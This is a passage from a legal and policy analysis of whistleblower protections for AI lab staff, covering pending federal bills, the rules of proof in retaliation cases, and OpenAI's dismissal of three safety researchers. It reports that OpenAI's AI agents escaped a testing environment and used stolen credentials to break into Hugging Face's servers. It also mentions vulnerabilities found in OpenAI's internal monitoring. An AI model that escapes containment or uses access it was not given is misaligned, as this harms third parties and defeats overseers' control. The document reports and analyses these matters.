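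A much shorter deadline could matter more. The Labor Department would follow the procedures in an aviation whistleblower statute, which gives employees 90 days to complain. An employee must complain before she can sue, so if she waited four months, she might lose her claim long before the six years ran out. The sponsors could prevent this by writing a longer deadline for complaints into the bill.

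#### Waivers and arbitration

No contract, company policy or condition of employment could take these rights away. An employer also could not require an employee to go through arbitration, a private alternative to a court case, before she sought relief. OpenAI's old exit agreements could not have stopped an employee from making a protected report to Congress, but could still have stopped her from criticising the company in public.

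### The arguments for the bill

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes a letter from 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode. The groups argue that employees, rather than regulators, have consistently been among the first to warn about new technologies, often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Coons (2025), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued on national security grounds that fear of retaliation should not silence employees, who know firsthand about practices that could endanger the country.

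Sayidali and colleagues also point out that Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank only after the damage was done, whereas lawmakers already know how AI companies have discouraged staff from speaking. They ask whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government before the company's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The answer is unclear under present law, but the bill would have protected her for reporting that the company was failing to respond appropriately to the danger, if she reasonably believed it.

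These arguments are persuasive about the gap in the law, but they don't show that the bill would lead many more people to speak up, because the bill does not require any official to investigate a warning about AI. The Labor Department would investigate only whether the employer had retaliated.

### The objections

The bill could spread security-sensitive information. A useful report about a security lapse would explain how someone could steal a model, and the employee could give it to any congressional office. The bill has no rules for storing such a report or limiting who reads it, and foreign spies would value a list of unrepaired flaws at American labs. Employees should still be protected, but they need a secure place to report. Congress could require one or two agencies to run a secure channel and tell employees to share technical details only there.

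Another objection is that the bill would encourage weak claims. Its second category is so broad that, read literally, it could cover an accountant who reports unpaid overtime at a company that was developing AI at the time. It could also apply to employers that only use AI, because the bill doesn't limit its definition of an employer to AI companies. Congress could narrow this category to violations that relate to AI without weakening protection for people who report dangers.

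Weak reports of danger are harder to identify. If 50 employees gave warnings like Warning A and each was right about the 2 percent chance, on average only one warning would be followed by a disaster. The other 49 would look like false alarms. Judging these warnings by what happened later would punish employees whose estimates were accurate, so it makes sense to ask what the employee reasonably believed when she spoke.

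Suppose officials spent $500,000 investigating each of the 50 warnings and prevented the one disaster. They would spend $25 million to save 400 lives, or $62,500 per life. The U.S. Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $10 million. The return would be much worse if most warnings were careless, if investigators often missed the real danger, or if inquiries delayed valuable products. But the investigations could cost many times more, or succeed far less often, and still be worthwhile.

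### Gaps that supporters admit

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but recommend changing much more than the phrase about an appropriate response.

Gitau and colleagues are most concerned about outside evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organisation, neither employed nor paid by the lab, may see that the lab has published only its favourable results. Under the bill's wording, her own employer could not fire her for telling Congress, because the ban on retaliation isn't limited to reports about that employer. The lab, however, could cut off her access or stop working with her organisation. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

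Another gap is that the bill promises double back pay without mentioning shares or options. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as thin and contested. For an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and is out of work for a year, double back pay would be $557,000 if it covered only her cash salary, but $1,114,000 if it included the equity. That difference could easily decide whether a senior employee thinks the risk is worth taking.

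The bill also contains no specific protection for immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose letting a whistleblower on a work visa stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint is pending. Winning her job back would help her much less if she had already had to move her family abroad.

Their other main proposals are:

- Cover violations of state AI laws. An employee who reported only that a lab had broken SB 53 would have to rely on state protection.
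- Forbid employers to impede reports, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does. The bill makes an unlawful waiver ineffective, but a frightening contract could still keep someone quiet if she didn't know that.
- Let courts order an employer to keep a whistleblower in her job while the case continues.
- Fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue the maximum would be $50 million, compared with $10,000 under California law.
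- Protect disclosures to the public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. Classified information would not qualify.

Some of these proposals would make the bill harder to pass. A right to go public would revive the argument over leaks, and a percentage fine would give large companies a strong reason to oppose it. Including equity and clarifying the deadlines would arouse much less opposition and help almost everyone the bill is meant to protect.

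### The defence bill amendment and the Great American AI Act

On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also submitted Senate amendment 6115, which would attach the protections to the annual defence bill, a bill Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792 and think the amendment has the best chance of reaching a vote. They also say it adds contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

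Amendment 6115 was one of more than 200 amendments to the bill that the Congressional Record (2026) lists for that day alone. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means senators could call it up but had not adopted it.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much larger proposal, a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It combines transparency rules and outside checks on AI companies with whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues count the draft as progress only "to an extent" and consider S. 1792 the strongest proposal.

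The draft would also preempt, or override, some state laws. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it would for three years block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Generally applicable laws would survive, so New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5 should remain in force. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

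S. 1792 contains no preemption clause. An employee in New York could use whichever of the two laws suited her case better.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte introduced another bill in the U.S. Congress, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). None of its nine sections protects employees against retaliation.

It would, however, give an official the power to act on a warning, which SB 53 largely does not. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company uses only internally. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order could last 90 days. Someone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

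The bill would give employees only a limited way to reach that official. Members of the public could confidentially report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. An employee could presumably do the same, but the Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers and could choose whether to review those from the public. The evaluator's failed test also might not count as an incident, because nothing has happened yet. The bill provides a separate channel for reporting catastrophic risk, but only large developers could use it.

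Licensed outside assessors would have better access, because they could examine the records and staff of the largest companies. They would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. An employee might therefore get her warning to the government by telling an assessor, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing her for it.

#### What would happen to state protection

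Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or reports of safety incidents. It would not affect generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so New York's section 740, California's section 1102.5 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act should all remain in force.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions are harder to classify. They target AI developers, so the exception for general laws doesn't cover them. But a ban on firing an employee isn't a rule about what the developer discloses, audits or reports, so it should fall outside the three areas. The anonymous internal channel is more vulnerable, because SB 53 makes the company tell an employee how it is responding to her report, and a lab could argue that this is a disclosure to a "person" about how it manages catastrophic risk.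 The word "new" is also unclear, because SB 53 was already in force when Obernolte introduced the bill.

Even if the ban on retaliation survived, employees could have fewer violations to report. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk anywhere. The FRONTIER Act would penalise false statements only in certain documents, such as the report that accompanies a new or substantially modified model, the registration statement that large developers file, and the largest developers' responses to outside assessments. If an executive falsely told journalists that the evaluator's model had passed its test, the billing engineer could currently report a violation of SB 53, but she might have no violation to report if section 9 displaced that rule.

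Large developers would have up to a year after the bill became law to publish a safety framework under the federal rules, but section 9 has no delayed start. During that year, a lab could abandon a promise in its existing framework without clearly breaking state or federal law.

Congress could avoid most of these problems by adding S. 1792's protections to the FRONTIER Act and expressly preserving state whistleblower laws. Employees would then be protected when they reported a danger that their company was mishandling, and the government would have the power to stop it.

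### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the four proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Protection for employees | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792 | Covers security lapses, federal violations and failures to respond appropriately to dangers | Referred to the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee in May 2025 |
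| Senate amendment 6115 | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Submitted in June 2026 and left on the table |
| Great American AI Act | Has its own whistleblower provisions | Released as a discussion draft in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | None | Introduced in July 2026 |

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

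Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. The defence bill is the most plausible route before then, because the others would need floor time that Congress rarely gives to contested bills in its last weeks. If the amendment fails too, Grassley and Coons will have to start again in the new Congress.

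## Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

Even under a strong statute, a lab will rarely admit that it fired someone for giving a warning. If the evaluator goes to the attorney general and loses her job a month later, the lab will probably cite a reorganisation, weak performance or a breach of its information rules. She then has to prove that her warning contributed to her dismissal.

### The order of proof

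Sarbanes-Oxley, California's section 1102.5 and SB 53 divide the burden between the two sides in much the same way:

1. The employee shows that she made a protected disclosure.
2. She shows that the employer knew or suspected that she had made it.
3. She shows that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment.
4. If she succeeds, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

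Step 2 is easy for someone who warned her own manager. It is harder for someone who used an anonymous hotline, because she has to show that her employer identified her. Anonymity does make retaliation less likely, since an employer can't retaliate against a person it has not identified.

Direct evidence for step 3 is rare. Employees usually rely on the timing of the dismissal, changes in the employer's explanation, or colleagues who kept their jobs after doing what the employee was supposedly dismissed for.

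The U.S. Supreme Court made step 3 easier in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew his reports. UBS fired him in February 2012 and blamed job cuts. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors they must find "retaliatory intent".

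The Supreme Court has unanimously held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley must prove that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, but not that anyone acted out of ill will. A manager who removes a whistleblower from her job because he sincerely thinks she would be happier elsewhere can still break the law.

After Murray's victory, a divided appeals court ordered a new trial in February 2025 because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect" the decision, which the court considered too loose. UBS had fired him 13 years earlier.

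California's leading case is *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for the paint manufacturer PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mis-tint slow-selling paint so that the company would not have to buy it back from a shop. He complained to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal judge rejected his claim because he hadn't shown that this reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he didn't have to. Under section 1102.5, an employee can win even if the employer's stated reason was genuine, provided the disclosure also contributed to the dismissal and the employer can't prove that it would have dismissed the employee for the stated reason alone.

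Suppose the evaluator's lab dismisses every tester who scores below 60 in a review. Her manager gives her 54 and tells a colleague that her report lowered her score by a few points. The report contributed to her low score, so she gets past step 3. The lab replies that without the report she would have scored about 58 and still lost her job. If jurors think that is 65 percent likely, the lab would win under the ordinary civil standard, which requires only a likelihood above 50 percent. It should lose under the clear and convincing standard, which has no fixed percentage but in California means "highly probable".

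New York's section 740 covers more kinds of warning but is less favorable to workers on proof. It forbids retaliation "because" of a disclosure and has no contributing factor clause, so a worker may have to show that she would have kept her job if she had not made the disclosure.

### The Hugging Face incident and METR

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how much can depend on step 1. The dispute grew partly out of the attack on Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers to find information they needed for a task.

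Members of Congress complained to Sam Altman that the company had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the relevant logs. The Office of Rep. Casar published their letter, which also called for hearings and a full investigation.

OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, was METR's technical point of contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

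Outside investigators were clearly useful by then. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by Koch and two other critics of OpenAI, says that the company disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outsiders found it. On September 12, Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Later that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", but an employee can't enforce a moral obligation.

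### The dismissals and OpenAI's explanation

News broke on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on its safety team. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

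OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was or what each person did with it. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to contact with METR.

The researchers say they heard more specific reasons:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
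- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.
- Balesni says he heard that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as Koch quotes him. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

### The researchers' letter

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Much of it concerns "monitorability", or how well people can detect dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. All three had worked on an industry paper about monitorability. They wrote that the most advanced models were becoming harder to monitor, and that companies should not make them even harder to monitor while safety depends on it.

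On September 1, *The Information* published a story about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the security concerns it raised. The researchers denied being the story's source and said the leak had damaged their efforts to agree on limits with other companies. They also denied telling the press about their dismissals. They had heard a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

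Korbak and Balesni answered different accusations. Korbak said that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing its policies as the work went on, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable. He said that board members and senior executives knew of this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

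Wang said an executive had given her access to the email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove the access, but the department did not. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for cutting back METR's access. They also wanted written rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. They wrote that if conduct considered normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

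OpenAI replied the next day. It said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News reported that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI and the three disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear at the time.

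### The Signal messages

*The Wall Street Journal* reported new details on October 22, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises. OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved for such conversations, but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

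Disappearing messages could hurt either side in court. OpenAI could argue that using them suggests the researchers were breaking the rules. But many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and the company might be unable to prove what the missing messages contained. The researchers, however, would also have lost evidence that could have cleared them.

Also in October, METR published the results of a separate three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, run with Redwood Research, another research group. The two groups found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood that summer. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting production, but METR had not checked the fixes. The test ended on August 11, so its publication doesn't show whether evaluators kept the same access after the dismissals. EconoTimes reported on October 23 that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors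 and had promised details in the coming weeks.

### Is an outside evaluator a protected recipient?

If Korbak sued in California and proved that OpenAI fired him for talking to METR, he could still lose at step 1. Both California statutes protect disclosures only to officials and certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. If no other law or contract protected the conversations, OpenAI could fire an at-will employee over them, even if they were useful and harmless.

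His lawyers could argue that METR was acting as the company's own investigator, since OpenAI had asked it to look into the incident. That argument would be difficult because the statutes refer to employees and to people with authority over the employee, and OpenAI brought METR in for its independence.

Talking to METR was Korbak's job, which would help him somewhat. Section 1102.5 protects a disclosure even if making it is part of the employee's duties, so OpenAI could not defeat his claim by arguing that he was only doing his job. But the rule does not add METR to the list of recipients to whom protected disclosures can be made.

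The content of the conversations also matters, and most of it is not public. An engineer who answers an investigator's technical questions is not necessarily reporting a danger or a violation of law. The content would support his claim better if he had said that OpenAI's public statements about the incident were false, because SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. Even then, the investigator would not be one of the recipients the law covers.

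Balesni's contacts with other companies fit the statutes even less well, because trying to agree on industry-wide limits is closer to negotiating than to reporting. Going by the reason Wang says OpenAI gave her, her case involves no disclosure to an outsider. Jurors who believed her account of the email might think the dismissal unfair, but it would be retaliation under these laws only if a protected disclosure contributed to it.

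A claim based on what they said inside OpenAI would be more promising. All three worked on safety, so SB 53 probably covered them. If one of them had told a superior that a loss of monitorability was creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and had reasonable cause to believe it, that report would qualify without relying on METR. The letter says they could raise safety concerns openly at OpenAI, but does not identify a warning of this kind. OpenAI could reply that they were discussing research priorities, or a danger too distant to be specific.

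If they could identify such a warning, they would have to connect it to the dismissals. Their managers presumably knew their views, which would satisfy step 2. For step 3 they could point to the abrupt dismissals, the lack of written reasons in Korbak's case, and the remarks about outside safety groups. But those remarks, if OpenAI made them, concern contacts that were probably unprotected, so they would be evidence of retaliation only if they also showed annoyance at the internal warnings.

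At step 4, OpenAI would need to prove its explanation, not just state it. The most useful evidence would be a written rule that existed before the conduct, proof that each researcher knew of the rule, and examples of other employees the company had dismissed for similar breaches. If colleagues had used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, the defence would be much weaker. OpenAI could win if the investigation had found a serious leak, even if the researchers' warnings had also contributed to their dismissal.

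Koch argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. If the accusation is true, the company acted badly, but a promise to share information doesn't authorise every message an employee sends to evaluators. Whoever is right about the facts, employees who speak candidly to outside evaluators have less legal protection than they would if they spoke to their own boss. Yet governments and companies increasingly rely on these evaluators to find out what labs are doing.

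Legislators could close this gap by adding evaluators to the list of protected recipients. The rule could cover only evaluators that the company itself has engaged and that have agreed to keep trade secrets confidential, and only disclosures on the subject they are examining. The company would have little ground for complaint, because it would already have chosen to trust these evaluators. Protecting disclosures to any nonprofit that calls itself an evaluator would go too far, because some might not keep secrets safe.

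### Two other dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 raises the opposite problem, because the recipient of his disclosure qualified but its content may not have. He had sent a memo about weak security to the company's board, which has authority over its staff. But section 1102.5 would have protected the memo only if he had reasonable cause to believe that it disclosed a violation of law, and SB 53 did not yet exist.

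According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for alleged leaking, along with Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who had also spent time on the safety team. The report described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove Altman. According to thezvi, Aschenbrenner says that before his dismissal the company questioned him at length about his views on safety, his team's loyalty and what he had done during that attempt. OpenAI denies that the dismissal was linked to his security concerns. If his account is accurate, the questions could suggest that the company cared about more than the leak, but whistleblower law does not protect loyalty in a boardroom fight.

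In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company says she discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies discriminating against anyone (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*).

Beiermeister made a protected disclosure only if she warned a superior about something she reasonably believed to be unlawful, such as a failure to keep illegal material away from children. Opposing a product is not enough by itself. If she did give such a warning, *Lawson* would let her argue that it contributed to her dismissal even if OpenAI sincerely believed the complaint against her. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the complaint alone. Outsiders can't judge that without seeing the evidence and knowing how OpenAI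 treated other executives accused of the same thing.

### How Sarbanes-Oxley complaints fared

Sarbanes-Oxley offers the closest thing to a track record for the employee-friendly standard, because employees have used it since 2002. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly found that only 3.6 percent of employees who filed complaints in the first three years won at the first stage, when Labor Department investigators decide a complaint, and 6.5 percent won on appeal within the department.

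The 3.6 percent success rate, about one in 28, is roughly seven times the rate in the intelligence agencies' 190 reprisal cases. The comparison is loose because the two sets of complaints arose under different laws.

Legal requirements were a bigger obstacle than the burden of proof. Moberly found that officials rejected many complaints on legal grounds, such as a missed deadline or an employer the law did not cover. The favourable standard in *Murray* helps only employees whose cases reach the question of why they lost their jobs. The deadline in the cases Moberly studied was 90 days, the same as S. 1792 would set for AI workers. Congress doubled it to 180 days in 2010, so employees today should do better than his findings suggest.

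### Thirty whistleblowers

Complaint statistics leave out people who never filed a claim. Beri and Baker instead followed individual whistleblowers from discovery to aftermath. They randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. Sixteen cases involved companies, 13 involved governments and one involved a nonprofit.

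Employers or others retaliated against at least 17 of the 30, or 57 percent. The figure could be as high as 67 percent because the records were unclear in some cases. The study uses ranges like this throughout:

| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
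| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually reported outside it. This makes the limits on who can receive a protected report more serious. A person whose managers ignore her tends to report elsewhere, and under SB 53 she could lose protection when she most needs it.

The study also found doubt that anyone would act in 40 to 83 percent of cases, and fear of retaliation in 43 to 83 percent. These ranges overlap too much to confirm or refute the earlier claim by Ganz and Koch that the main deterrent is the expectation that nothing will happen.

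Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker suspect that anonymous whistleblowers are underrepresented because they seldom become famous, and that stress led some people to make poor decisions. They also suggest that going public can offer some protection, since everyone can see if the employer then retaliates. Going public would make the employer's knowledge easy to prove at step 2, though the law usually wouldn't protect lab staff for going public.

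The sample has serious limits, which the study acknowledges. It includes only people whose reports succeeded, and most of them are well known. A whistleblower may be famous partly because her employer treated her badly, which would push the retaliation figure up. The sample also misses people whose employers silenced them completely, which could push the figure down. It is small, too. Even if the lists were representative, 17 cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate between about 39 and 73 percent. The results are good evidence that retaliation is common in prominent cases, but the evaluator can't use them to estimate her own risk.

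Money was a motive in eight cases, and morality was a motive in at least 26. But only four people had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the study can't show how many more would speak up for a reward. Beri and Baker still recommend offering rewards, citing experiments and the SEC's program, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from a tip. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, and 47 people received awards, so an award is unlikely even in a well-funded program.

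A percentage also helps only if the penalties are large. SB 53's maximum fine for a false safety statement is $1 million, so a 30 percent share would be $300,000. An engineer who earns $557,000 a year would lose more than $300,000 in seven months out of work.

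## Whether staff could warn more safely inside a government AI project

Some people already work under both systems. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and five other companies agreed in May 2026 to put their most advanced AI on the Defense Department's classified networks. An engineer who maintains one of those models may need a security clearance even though she works for a private company. She would then owe secrecy to the company under a contract and to the government under criminal law.

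### The laws for contractors' staff

Section 4712 of Title 41 protects the staff of contractors to most federal agencies, and Section 4701 of Title 10 protects the staff of contractors to the Defense Department and NASA. Both laws bar a company from dismissing or demoting an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a violation of law connected with a federal contract. They also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

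She can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, the official overseeing the contract, law enforcement, a court, or a manager at her company responsible for handling misconduct. Neither law gives her a new right to reveal classified information, so classified test results still have to go through an authorised channel.

If the company retaliates, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency head then has 30 days to decide. If the agency refuses to help her or takes longer than 210 days, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. She only has to show that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the retaliation.

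When the House debated these laws in July 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam said that contractors' staff lack the protections civil servants have, according to the Congressional Record. But contractors' staff may at least be better off on remedies, because a civil servant who suffers a reprisal usually has to go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, where she can't get a jury.

That advantage disappears in intelligence work. Both laws exclude disclosures that relate to an intelligence agency's activities or reveal something the employee discovered while working on a contract for one. Suppose an engineer works on an Army logistics contract and a National Security Agency contract that use the same model, and she finds that the model helps people make biological weapons. If she discovers this during the Army work, section 4701 protects her when she tells the Defense Department's inspector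 general. If she discovers it during the National Security Agency work, she has to rely on section 3234 of Title 50, which forbids contractors to retaliate but gives her no right to sue.

### The contractors bill

The Senate has twice passed a bill to close this gap. The Lobby News' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* records that the Senate passed S. 874 by unanimous consent on April 29, 2026, and that the House had held it without a vote since May 4. On May 21 the Senate passed S. 4631, a bill with nearly the same title. The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, in July.

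The House passed S. 4631 with an amendment on December 2, so the bill goes back to the Senate, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026). It will lapse if the two chambers don't agree on a text by early January.

For cleared AI staff, the most important difference between the versions is how they treat intelligence work. The Senate's May text, which congress.wiki (2026) reprints, deletes the intelligence exclusions from both laws, while the House's July text keeps them. National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) says that both versions end the exemption, but the House bill does not. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* correctly says that the House bill doesn't cover intelligence contractors. If the December amendment follows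 the July text, both laws will still exclude the engineer's Tuesday discovery.

The two texts agree on most other points:

- A contractor's employee could refuse an order that would make her break a law connected with the contract. This wouldn't help an engineer whose managers told her to approve a dangerous model lawfully.
- Government officials would have no authority to ask a company to retaliate. At present a company can escape liability if an official with the necessary authority gave it no choice.
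- An inspector general could propose discipline for an official who made such a request.
- No contract could take away an employee's right to go to court, and no agreement could force her into arbitration instead.

The Senate text might also protect more people than its title suggests. It defines the people it protects to include employees of "an element of the intelligence community", and The Lobby News summarises S. 874 as protecting members of that community. On that reading, the evaluator at the National Security Agency could sue over a demotion, which she can't do now. But the phrase appears in a list of kinds of contractor and grant recipient, so a court could decide that it covers an intelligence agency only when the agency is acting as a contractor or grant recipient. Congress should clarify which reading it intends.

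### One engineer before and after a takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, made the best-known case for a government project that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would take charge of building AI that outperforms people at almost everything. He argued that private labs can't protect the technology from foreign spies, and that decisions about it need a proper chain of command rather than a chief executive's judgment. He expected the companies to remain involved, much as defence manufacturers are today, while a few hundred core researchers moved to a secure site.

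Suppose this happens to the evaluator at the California lab, an engineer by training. She keeps her job and runs the same test on the same model, which still helps people make biological weapons.

Before the government takes over a private AI lab, an employee's test result is at most a trade secret. Under the main executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if someone produces it for the government. They couldn't classify a private lab's test report just because it alarmed them, but they could classify it once the lab worked for the government. A copy on the employee's home laptop, which might have been a breach of contract before the takeover, could become evidence of a felony if she kept it afterward.

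An employee inside a government AI project would also have fewer people she could warn. California's attorney general has no general right to see classified information. Company directors, outside evaluators and her own lawyer would need clearances before they could read her report. Many of her colleagues could never get clearances because they aren't U.S. citizens. They would have to leave the secret work, and nobody could rely on them to notice a danger in it.

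Her new protection depends on which agency runs the project and whether she still works for a company. The table compares three possible jobs, assuming her test results become classified in the second and third.

| | Private lab in California | Contractor to the Energy Department, outside intelligence | Contractor to the National Security Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that protects a report of danger | SB 53 | Section 4712 | Section 3234 |
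| Who can see her full results | The state attorney general, a federal authority, certain managers | An inspector general and other authorised recipients | An inspector general, and the intelligence committees if it is an urgent concern |
| Who decides a claim over a dismissal | A court | The agency, then a jury if she sues | The agency head |
| Likely consequence of telling a reporter | Dismissal or a civil lawsuit | Possible prosecution | Possible prosecution |
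| After she leaves | She can use public facts to criticise the lab unless she has agreed not to | Lifelong secrecy, perhaps with prepublication review | Lifelong secrecy, very likely with prepublication review |

If the government made a staff member a civil servant, she would be covered by the Whistleblower Protection Act at the Energy Department, but by the weaker intelligence statutes at the National Security Agency. The choice of agency would therefore matter more than the choice between public and private employment.

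State law would protect staff less after a government takeover of the project, because SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity. The project's secure site could also be on land under exclusive federal control, as some military bases are. State laws passed after the government gained that control usually don't apply there. SB 53 dates from 2025, so staff at an older base might lose its protection altogether.

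### Why a government project might be safer

Inside a government project, the law would protect more of the lab's staff when they report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects a safety evaluator but probably not a billing engineer who reads her report. Section 4712 would protect both, however few casualties the danger might cause. However, Congress could give them the same protection by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, without taking over the lab. New York and Illinois already protect many lab employees who report dangers. If the project belonged to an intelligence agency, staff would have a right to report dangers but could not go to court to enforce it.

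Government also has investigators who can lawfully read classified information. An inspector general could examine the evaluator's results, demand her agency's records and question her managers. California's officials would struggle to do the same at a private lab. LawAI says the state's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services need access to specialised expertise to properly assess a warning about catastrophic AI risk.

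But inspectors general may lack that expertise too. A career contract auditor might not know whether 10 successful jailbreaks in 500 attempts should stop a release. A legal right to records also doesn't guarantee getting them in practice, as Christopher Fox found when he needed another agency's.

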